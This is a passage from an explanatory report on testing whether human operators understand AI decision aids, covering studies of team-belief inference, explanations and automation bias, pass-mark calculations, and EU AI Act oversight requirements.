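A computer can update such probabilities after every action. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to simulated heart surgery in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*. Near the end of an operation, an anaesthetist gives the patient protamine to reverse heparin, a blood thinner. Protamine has to go in gradually over 5 to 10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. Heparin always goes in all at once, so an inexperienced resident may assume that protamine does too. The surgeon is on the other side of a sterile drape and can't see the mistake.

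For each team member, the method compares the possible beliefs, in this case "gradually" and "all at once". It calculates

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(action 1 | belief) × P(action 2 | belief) × …

where the probability of each action also depends on the state of the operation at the time. It then picks the most probable belief for each person and reports a misalignment if these beliefs differ. This is the calculation from the ambush example, except that every action has its own ratio.

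The researchers generated 300 artificial operations, and in 155 of them the resident had the wrong belief. The algorithm made its prediction when the surgeon asked for the protamine, before any harm was possible. It relied mainly on how much the resident had communicated, because the researchers had assumed that residents who understand the task talk more. The algorithm caught 119 of the 155 wrong beliefs, or 77%. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the team agreed.

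Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when the aim is to prevent harm. But half of their simulated residents were wrong, and the proportion would presumably be much lower in a real hospital. If it were 5%, the algorithm would catch about 38 of 50 misalignments in 1,000 operations and raise about 426 false alarms. Only about one warning in 12 would be right, and surgical teams might well start to ignore the warnings.

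The test also favoured the algorithm, because the researchers gave it the same rules they had written to control the simulated staff. Real staff will not follow any set of rules so closely.

The simulation shows why a tester should log actions as well as outcomes. In 31 operations, the resident gave the whole dose at once and the patient had no reaction. A tester who looked only for harm would have counted those operations as successes. The full record always showed the mistake, but too late to prevent it.

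Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on people in *Socratic*. Each participant worked with a robot teammate on two computer tasks: carrying heavy boxes that both had to lift, and rescuing flood victims. The two could not communicate, and neither could see the whole scene. Forty participants first performed the tasks while clicking where they meant to go next, and a program learned from these records how intentions show up in actions.

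In a second study, 30 people worked with an AI coach and 30 without. When the coach inferred that teammates' plans conflicted badly enough to justify an interruption, it paused the task and recommended a move. Coached teams averaged 90.8 points in the box task, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams, and rescued an average of 6.1 of the seven flood victims, compared with 5.3.

These gains don't show that the coach had correctly inferred what people intended. It could see the whole scene, and it told participants where to go, so they might have done just as well with the same recommendations from a coach that didn't infer their intentions. A third group with such a coach would have settled this. To use the method for diagnosis, a tester would also have to compare the inferred intentions with what participants said they intended.

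### Classifying breakdowns and following them over time

Actions can reveal that something has gone wrong between teammates without showing what kind of misunderstanding it is. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, look for the misunderstanding in what teammates say to each other. They distinguish four types of discrepancy, illustrated here with two operators who share the vehicle aid:

- a false belief, which contradicts the known facts ("it's read the ambush report")
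- a contradiction, where one operator thinks Plan A is under way and the other thinks it isn't
- an omission, where one operator knows that a road has closed and the other has never heard about it
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or refutes ("it seems to do worse in the mornings")

In the study, 20 pairs of people played a video game with four eight-minute levels. One player had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had powerful binoculars but relied on the first player to know what to photograph. A language model identified 1,447 discrepancies in transcripts of their conversations, or about 18 per pair in each level. The totals ranged from 44 to 176 per pair.

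Most of the discrepancies were omissions, and false beliefs were rare, at least partly because the game gave one player information that the other lacked. Many omissions may also be harmless, because teammates with different jobs don't need to know all the same things. In many pairs, contradictions became less frequent from the first level to the last, while omissions stayed more stable. The researchers suggest that pairs with many omissions need a more structured way to pass on information, and that pairs who keep contradicting each other need to talk through the disagreement.

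A pair's average number of discrepancies in the first three levels correlated moderately (0.56) with the number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently had more discrepancies than others. It doesn't show that an early misunderstanding leads to a later one. Their evidence that discrepancies harm performance is also weak, because they compared only two pairs' scores on identifying targets. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 and the other scored 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

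A belief can also be right at the start of a mission and wrong by the end. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge in how they understand the work, and have to rebuild it. People and AI agents can still consult the recorded plans and goals, but what these mean for the work changes. The researchers drew on their own experience and two qualitative studies of teams to develop the framework, and they say it has not yet been tested prospectively.

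Halfway through a long simulated mission, a tester might change the commander's priority from speed to concealment without updating the weights in the AI aid that recommends vehicle routes. An operator who knew at the start which weights the aid used may keep accepting its fast, conspicuous routes. Asking her which weights the aid is using, both before and after the change, would show whether she had failed to notice the new priority or had assumed that the aid would adjust to it.

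### Reviewing the mission afterwards

After-action review is a debriefing method from military training. Soon after an exercise, the participants compare what they expected to happen with what happened, discuss why the two differed, and decide what to do next time. Researchers have adapted it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), which guides people through similar questions about an AI's decisions.

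For the ambush mission, the tester could replay the recording and stop it just before the recommendation appears. The operator says which plan she expected the aid to choose and why. The tester then shows her the aid's choice and the inputs it used, and asks her why they don't include an intelligence report. If she says the aid must have received the report through another channel, the tester has found a belief that a lecture on the aid's inputs might not have changed. Finally, the operator writes down what she will check the next time a report arrives.

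The evidence for AAR/AI is encouraging but limited. Koujalgi and colleagues cite an experiment by Khanna and colleagues in which explanations were significantly more effective for assessing an AI when people also used this structured review. People with and without the review had the same explanations, so its structure seems to have helped. But assessing an AI differs from running a mission with one, so the result does not show that operators who use AAR/AI make fewer simulator errors.

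Replays can also distort the record of what participants intended. In the first *Socratic* study, participants watched a replay after each trial and could correct the destinations they had reported. This lets them fix wrong clicks, but by then they know how the trial turned out, and some may report what they should have intended instead. A tester should keep both the original answer and the correction.

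A review also teaches the operator, so it has to come after the missions that measure what she already believes. To check whether the review worked, the tester can run a new mission some days later with the same logic but different details, such as a report of a flooded tunnel. A second mission, with a report about a road that neither plan uses, would show whether she has learned what the aid leaves out or has only become wary of reports.

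### What DASH 3 measured

Realistic exercises with professional operators can fail to test the operators' mental models. In 2025, the US Air Force held DASH 3, the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Seven developer teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on AI tools that generate battle plans. For example, a tool might choose a bomber's route and arrange for other aircraft to refuel it and suppress enemy air defences.

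DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machines' plans were viable and tactically valid. This compares the best machines with typical human performance, so the average machine's advantage was probably smaller.

The published figures measure speed and plan quality, not whether operators knew when a machine's plan would fail. An operator who approved every plan from the best tool would have been right 97% of the time and would have appeared to judge it very well. But 50 plans would have included only one or two bad ones, too few to tell whether the operator could recognize them. One American officer said her trust had grown because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point, but this does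 not show whether she could tell which part of a plan still needed work. The organizers also observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, so operators had no chance to show that they could catch one.

The exercise's simulation did not fully include weather, so the staff announced events such as airfield closures themselves. A tester could have checked operators' understanding of the AI tool by announcing a closure, withholding it from the tool, and recording whether operators rejected plans that still used the airfield. Asking them afterwards what weather information the tool had would have distinguished those who misunderstood the tool from those who missed the announcement.

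The Air Force followed DASH with a larger two-week exercise called MASH in May 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reported in July that the analysis was still under way. The officer in charge described early trends toward faster decisions and more viable options for commanders, as in DASH.

He also said that the AI tools in this programme had automated three functions: identifying possible entities in incoming data, matching them with available forces, and generating courses of action. When one tool's output feeds the next, an operator can know how the planner works and still approve a bad plan because an earlier tool misclassified a civilian convoy as military. To test for this, exercise designers could plant an error in a single tool's output and ask operators who reject the final plan where they think the error occurred.

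## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

A vendor offers the hospital a new version of the readmission aid that explains every rating. In a trial, the doctors like the explanations and predict the aid's ratings better after reading them. The hospital still has to compare doctors' decisions about patients with and without the explanations, because neither result shows that those decisions will improve.

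### Four conditions, scored separately

A full comparison has four conditions: the doctor alone, the aid alone, the doctor with the aid's advice, and the doctor with the advice and an explanation. The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. Comparing them with the doctor alone shows whether the advice helps, and comparing them with the aid alone, which requires no participants, shows whether the doctor adds anything. Doctors may remember patients they have already judged, so each doctor should see different patients in each condition, or the tester should use different doctors.

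Comparing people who get explained advice only with people working alone can hide the fact that the AI does better by itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the experiment by Bansal and others that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, lists several earlier studies of explained advice. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The AI also did better alone than with a person in the listed studies of house prices, loan defaults and low blood oxygen.

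The tester also has to score the cases where the aid is right separately from those where it is wrong. The table gives invented counts of correct decisions for 100 difficult patients, 60 of whom the aid rates correctly.

| Condition | Aid right (60 patients) | Aid wrong (40 patients) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 39 | 24 | 63 |
| Aid alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Doctors with advice | 48 | 20 | 68 |
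| Doctors with advice and explanation | 54 | 16 | 70 |

The explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept the aid's rating, whether it is right (from 80% to 90%) or wrong (from 50% to 60%). They accept six more right ratings but also four more wrong ones (24 instead of 20), so overall accuracy rises by only two points. The explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong rating is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

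When there are two possible decisions, the change in accuracy is easy to calculate. If an explanation raises acceptance by *a* in both columns and the aid is right on a share *p* of the cases, accuracy changes by

*a* × *p* − *a* × (1 − *p*) = *a*(2*p* − 1).

On ordinary patients, whom the aid might rate correctly 90% of the time, the same explanation would therefore raise the doctors' accuracy from 77% to 85%, but only because they would accept the aid's ratings more often. They would have scored 90% by accepting every rating.

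### Easier to predict, harder to correct

An explanation can make an AI easier to predict and its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model added up fixed amounts for features such as bathrooms and floor area, using two features for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw the amounts (a "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

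Participants who saw the transparent two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of participants who saw the eight-feature black box, although following the model more closely would have improved their estimates. On typical apartments, participants with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than those without one, but the model alone was more accurate than any group.

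The last two apartments were chosen to test whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see how the model priced bathrooms corrected this error less than those given a black-box model. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, participants without a model gave the best estimates and those with a transparent model gave the worst. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

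Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the clear models gave people too much to look at. In their fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared. The evidence about mistakes is consistent but narrow, because it comes from members of the public judging two apartments that were unusual in the same way.

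This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on prediction tests alone. A doctor who sees that the readmission aid adds points for each previous admission can predict that a man with six admissions will get a high score, but she may not notice that all six were planned visits for the same treatment.

### Choosing between explanations

Prediction tests and ratings can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between two kinds of explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments about food. In one, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate as above a certain percentage of fat. In the other, 102 people classified the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it had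 identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and people who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Share preferring it after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring it after deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

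Performance differed significantly only when the AI was wrong, and people caught more of its errors with the similar plates than with the list of ingredients. Prediction scores would not have revealed this difference, and the preferences of people who had made real decisions would have favored the list.

Buçinca and colleagues think that people must study an AI's explanations to predict its answers, but can ignore them when making decisions and often do. In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, like the people in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them pay more attention, so operators who think aloud during a decision test may use explanations more carefully than they would at work.

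Explained advice led to better decisions than advice alone in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice and 74% with explained advice. This is some of the best early evidence for explanations, but only 19 people received advice without an explanation, and the people who received explanations did no better than the AI. The researchers also don't report whether the six-point gain over plain advice came from cases where the AI was right or wrong. By the formula above, a 12-point increase in acceptance of all advice would be enough to produce that gain.

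### Comparing explanations with a confidence score

Most AI systems can display a confidence score, which takes less work to produce than an explanation and less time to read. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* therefore compares explained advice with advice that comes with a confidence score. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 law school admission questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people alone, which gave people and the AI more chance to correct each other than in the earlier studies, where the AI was usually much more accurate.

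On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence were right 89% of the time. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, accuracy was 88%. For books and law questions too, advice with a confidence score beat both the person and the AI alone, and explanations brought no significant improvement.

Scoring decisions separately for right and wrong advice reveals effects that the averages hide. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as in the invented table. For book reviews, however, explanations improved decisions by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes obvious.

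The researchers also tried an explanation that gave reasons for both the AI's first and second choices whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. When they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

The explanations for the law questions may have been unusually persuasive. The AI could not produce reasonable ones, so the researchers adapted them from an exam preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same style. Participants who received wrong advice therefore also saw a competent argument for it. This may overstate the harm done by an AI whose reasoning is obviously flawed when its answer is wrong, but the explanations are a fair imitation of those from a language model that can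 argue fluently for a wrong answer.

### Newer evidence from language-model aids

Most of these experiments are older than today's language models. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, give some idea of what has changed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

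| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If doctors' test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures would mean that doctors with AI scored 5.3 points higher than doctors alone, but 3.5 points lower than whichever did better alone, the doctors or the AI. The two figures come from different sets of results. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include the AI's performance alone, so most of these researchers could not tell whether adding a person improved on the AI.

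The newer analysis also contains the most encouraging recent result for explanations. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (*p* = .002). But this result comes from comparing different experiments, not from randomly assigning people to explained or unexplained advice within one experiment. The systems that gave explanations may have been better, or the tasks may have suited them. The gain is also relative to people working alone, so explanations could produce it just by leading people to accept more advice from a mostly accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and say they do not establish causes.

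AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers found that crowdworkers, the online workers who took part in most of the experiments described above, benefited less from AI than other participants did. Trained operators may therefore gain more from AI than these experiments suggest, though not necessarily more from its explanations.

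The writing-assistant experiment in *From Use to Oversight* tests this more directly, though its participants were novices with such tools. Those who also received an explanation of how the assistant worked accepted more of its planted errors than those who learned only how to use it.

Everyone in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained errors. In interviews, participants said they chose suggestions mainly for their style and relevance. The researchers think those who knew how the assistant worked may have paid more attention to content than to spelling. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. The extra explanation covered how the assistant produced its suggestions, which did little to help people decide whether a particular sentence needed correcting.

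In both the vehicle and storm-relief experiments, extra information made people more willing to accept advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.

### When checking is worth the effort

These results do not rule out that some explanations help. An operator needs a reason to check the AI's advice, and a good explanation can provide one or make checking easier. Suppose the aid has a probability *p* of being right, accepting a wrong rating does harm worth *L* minutes of a doctor's time, and checking takes *c* minutes and always reveals a mistake. Checking is worthwhile when

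(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If the aid is right 90% of the time and a mistake wastes 30 minutes, checking saves 3 minutes on average. A doctor who needs 8 minutes to read the whole record would do better to accept the rating unchecked. If the explanation links the rating to a kidney result from Tuesday that she can look up in one minute, she should check it.

The formula suggests three ways to improve decisions. An explanation can reduce *c* by making the answer quick to verify. The hospital can raise the doctor's stake, *L*, by rewarding her for catching mistakes. Or it can tell her which kinds of cases have a low *p*. If she knows that the aid is right about only 60% of elderly patients, checking its answer for one of them saves 12 minutes on average, and even reading the whole record is worthwhile.

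Some evidence suggests that people are less likely to use explanations to check an AI's reasoning when checking takes more effort. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a sample of participants described how they had used the AI. Among those who mentioned its explanations, 17% of people judging reviews said they had used them to check its reasoning, compared with 2% of people answering law questions. A person can quickly see that a highlighted phrase misses the point of a beer review, but checking an argument about a law question can take as much work as answering the question. However, these figures rely on participants' own accounts, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

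The similar plates in the food experiment were also easy to check. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures of fries made its mistake visible. Many of the 11 people who thought aloud said that mistakes were easier to identify from similar plates, but they agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw the plates. Some did not notice that the plates differed from the food in question, or thought they were close enough.

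In the review tasks, participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision and an extra 50 cents if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right only 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the 50-cent bonus by copying it. This may have helped people with AI advice outperform the AI, but the experiment cannot show the bonus's effect because everyone was offered it. Even with this bonus, explanations were no more useful than a confidence score.

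### Telling operators where the AI fails

Telling operators when an AI fails addresses their decision more directly than explaining its reasons does. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this kind of information with 225 people. Each person labelled 30 hotel reviews as real or fake, 30 satellite images by type of landscape, or 30 birds by species. A third worked alone, a third had AI advice, and a third had the same advice plus a warning on the ten items from groups where the AI was weak. For example, a warning might state that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of item.

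People with warnings were more accurate than people working alone on two of the three tasks, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points on hotel reviews and between 0 and 16 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. People with warnings also beat the AI on birds. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who received plain advice. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

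The best evidence that the warnings help comes from two similar woodpecker species, which the AI misidentified four times out of five. People who got the AI's advice without warnings did worse on these birds than people with no AI at all. The warnings removed this disadvantage, and people could tell the woodpeckers apart well once they stopped trusting the AI.

The warnings did not improve decisions on the hotel reviews where the AI was weak. The gain over working alone came from the other reviews, on which people relied more on the AI. The lack of improvement where the AI was weak is surprising because there were only two possible answers, and someone who knows that an AI is right 20% of the time can choose the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to do with the warning. Warnings for operators should therefore include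 an instruction, such as "Choose the other rating unless you have evidence for this one."

The comparison with plain advice slightly favours the warnings. The researchers told everyone with AI advice that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 items, and only the people who saw warnings got any correction to that figure. A hospital making this comparison should first tell both groups the AI's true overall accuracy.

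### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having operators decide before they see the AI's advice can also make them think about a case. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price all 12 apartments before telling them about the model. Participants then saw its predictions and could revise their own. Those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, possibly because they had looked at the apartments before the model's details could distract them.

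This method also makes it possible to measure how far advice moves each person, as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who prices an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million gives the advice a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1. This weight did not differ meaningfully between the two-feature clear model and the eight-feature black box, so people found the advice about equally persuasive whether or not they could see how the model worked.

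Other evidence on deciding first is mixed. According to Buçinca and colleagues, Green and Chen found that deciding first produced much more accurate final decisions than any other method they tried. But Fogliato and colleagues found no clear effect in their re-arrest experiment. The improvement in the apartment experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from comparing separate experiments. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to randomly assign operators to decide first or see the advice immediately.

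Judging patients before seeing the aid's advice takes effort, which the hospital may have bought the aid to save. If a doctor needs four minutes per patient, judging 30 patients this way takes two hours. She may also start entering quick guesses just to reach the advice. The hospital could limit the rule to types of patient on whom the aid is known to be weak, and record how long the first judgements take. A note like the one about unusual apartments might take even less effort, but only if somebody can tell in advance which cases are unusual.

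### Limits on what explanations can do

Even if the hospital chose its explanations well, time would remain one obstacle. The National Academies committee notes that busy operators can seldom absorb a long explanation. But more time alone does not solve the problem. Participants spent about a minute on each law question, compared with the 25 seconds allowed in the vehicle task, and explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Testers can measure the effect of time by giving operators advice with and without explanations, under both short and long deadlines.

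Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. The committee cites research in which explanations with no meaningful new information increased trust. An explanation that sounds as if a pilot wrote it may win a pilot's trust whether or not its reasoning is sound. Buçinca and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. A tester can check for this effect by showing one group of doctors an empty explanation, such as "This rating reflects the patient's history and current condition." If they accept as many wrong ratings as doctors who see the real explanation, the content of the real explanation is not helping doctors reject wrong ratings.

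Unfaithful explanations do not always harm decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, one of the researchers chose some of the highlighted phrases in the reviews by hand, so these phrases revealed nothing about how the AI worked. On beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but their decisions were not significantly better or worse. Unfaithful explanations are riskiest when operators use them to look for mistakes. If the readmission aid has failed to account for a missing blood test but its explanation gives the patient's mobility as the basis for the rating, the doctor will check the mobility record, find it correct and accept the rating. An average over all patients could easily hide this problem, so the test should include cases where the tester knows the cause of the error and the explanation omits it.

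Some AI reasoning is beyond the operator's expertise. The apartment experiments suggest that even a simple model can be too hard to follow. The model only multiplied and added, but people who saw all eight amounts in it were worse at predicting it than the other groups and made larger errors in their own estimates. The committee doubts that a full causal explanation of some deep-learning systems is possible. A simpler account may help the operator follow the reasoning, but she still needs enough skill to correct it. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who changed a language model's answers were right less often than the model had been. If operators do badly on cases beyond their expertise even with a clear warning, the hospital should send those cases to a specialist.

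In military work, the reasons for an AI's advice may be secret. A planning aid might avoid a bridge because of a report the operator is not cleared to read. The committee says the effects of withholding reasons in this way are unknown. One substitute is to tell the operator how reliable such advice has been, since Cabrera and colleagues' warnings helped with the woodpeckers without giving reasons. But an operator who knows only that such advice is right 19 times in 20 cannot tell when new information has made it obsolete. If she learns that enemy troops have left the area, she doesn't know whether they were the reason to avoid the bridge. A tester could study this in a simulator with invented secrets, giving some operators the full reason, others only the reliability figure and others neither, then removing the danger at the bridge halfway through the mission.

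## Setting a pass mark and retesting when the AI changes

After an operator takes the tests, somebody has to decide whether she may work with the aid. That decision depends on her score, which items she got wrong, how much harm those mistakes would do at work, and how easily she could have reached that score by luck.

### A good average can hide a dangerous gap

Suppose a tester gives an operator 64 missions with the vehicle aid, eight for each of eight statements in the reference description, and sets the pass mark at 52. The operator gets every mission right except the eight in which an intelligence report contradicts the aid's plan. She passes with 56, although her answers show that she would follow the aid's plan into an ambush missing from its data.

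To prevent this, the tester can require a separate pass on every safety-critical statement. A statement is safety-critical if an operator who believed the opposite could cause serious harm before anyone noticed. For the vehicle aid, the statement about intelligence reports is safety-critical. An operator who doesn't know that some correct plans contain small slips will just send the slower vehicle sometimes, so that item can be included in the average score.

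### Setting the mark by the cost of each mismatch

If the pass mark is too low, operators with a dangerous false belief will pass, and if it is too high, operators who understand the aid will fail. The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake.

The invented figures for the ambush missions show how to set the pass mark. Of every 100 operators, 20 wrongly think the aid reads intelligence reports. These 20 choose correctly 40% of the time, while the other 80 choose correctly 85% of the time. The table shows the expected results of a test with ten ambush missions.

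| Pass mark (out of 10) | Mistaken operators who pass (of 20) | Informed operators who fail (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 36.5 |

Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 fails 0.85 more mistaken operators and 10.4 more informed ones. This is worthwhile if passing a mistaken operator is more than about 12 times as bad as failing an informed one. Raising the mark again to 9 is worthwhile only if passing a mistaken operator is more than about 100 times as bad.

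Suppose that failing an informed operator leads to a day of needless retraining, and that losing a vehicle is as bad as losing 20 working days. If operators meet four ambush missions a year and each wrong choice loses the vehicle, a mistaken operator loses 4 × (0.85 − 0.40) = 1.8 more vehicles a year than an informed one, equivalent to 36 working days. Passing a mistaken operator is therefore 36 times as bad as failing an informed one, so the pass mark should be 8. The ratio would be far higher for a vehicle with people in it, but a mark of 9 fails almost half of the informed operators, so a longer test would be better than a higher mark.

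These calculations assume that an operator's errors are independent, so the tester should first rule out causes other than a poor understanding of the AI, such as overload, which can produce errors throughout a session.

A test with several safety-critical statements is harder to pass. An informed operator with a 5% chance of failing each of three statements has a 14% chance of failing at least one. The tester can let her retake the part she failed, but at a mark of 7, a second try also raises a mistaken operator's chance of passing from about 5% to 11%. Retraining should therefore come before the second attempt, which should use new missions.

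### How long the test should be

Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a longer test reduces both. The table compares two tests with the same pass mark of 81.25%, for operators whose true accuracy is 75% or 90%. True accuracy is the share of items an operator would get right on an endless supply of similar items.

| Test | Operator at 75% passes | Operator at 90% fails |
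|---|---|---|
| 16 items, mark of 13 | 40% | 7% |
| 64 items, mark of 52 | 16% | 1% |

The weaker operator has a good chance of passing a 16-item test, the length Hase and Bansal used for some of their prediction tests. With 64 items, about one such operator in six would pass.

Whether a tester has time for 64 items depends on the task. At 25 seconds each, 64 vehicle missions take 27 minutes. At the eight minutes that Anderson and colleagues allowed for most predictions with written reasons, 64 items would take more than eight hours. A tester who is short of time could give everyone 16 items, and give more only to those who score near the pass mark.

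### What the rules require

None of the main rules on human oversight of AI sets a test or a pass mark for operators. The most detailed rule is in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things. The table suggests a test for each.

| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | A test that would give evidence of it |
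|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Questions from the reference description, and a mission with a planted fault |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output | The share of wrong advice she accepts |
| Interpret its output correctly | Asking what a particular risk score means for a particular patient |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Correct and false overrides, counted separately |
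| Intervene or stop it | A timed drill |

Article 14 uses the word "enabled", qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", so it requires a provider to make understanding possible but doesn't require anyone to show that a particular doctor has understood. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations. It doesn't require anyone to check whether operators have read the instructions.

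*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the aim of human oversight under the Act, which is to minimise risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. A test built only from the aid's typical cases would therefore miss the situations that Article 14 is mainly about.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An operator who can define automation bias correctly can still accept four wrong ratings out of five.

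Article 26(2) also requires deployers to give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training, again without specifying how to measure that competence. Article 4 set a broader duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it. The article now requires only measures to support the development of that knowledge, on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. In practice, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), employers should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence.

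The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second date would apply to the readmission aid if it counted as a high-risk medical device. A system already in use by that date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a major update could create new legal duties as well as introduce new errors.

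The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training that helps operators understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, but it sets no examination or pass mark. A planning aid that only recommends search routes would probably fall outside the directive. Having a person approve each decision does not replace such a test. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

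A hospital or an air force therefore has to choose its own tests and pass marks, and should record the costs and error rates behind them so that an inspector can question them.

### Why a pass expires

A pass shows that an operator understood the version of the aid used in the test. The doctor whose readmission aid improved from 95% to 98% accuracy would have passed a test on the old version and then trusted the new version on patients it got wrong.

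Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one, then

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one got right. The paper says the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but that doesn't follow from the formula. In the hospital example, the old version is right about 950 patients in 1,000. All 20 of the new version's errors are new, but the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 0.98.

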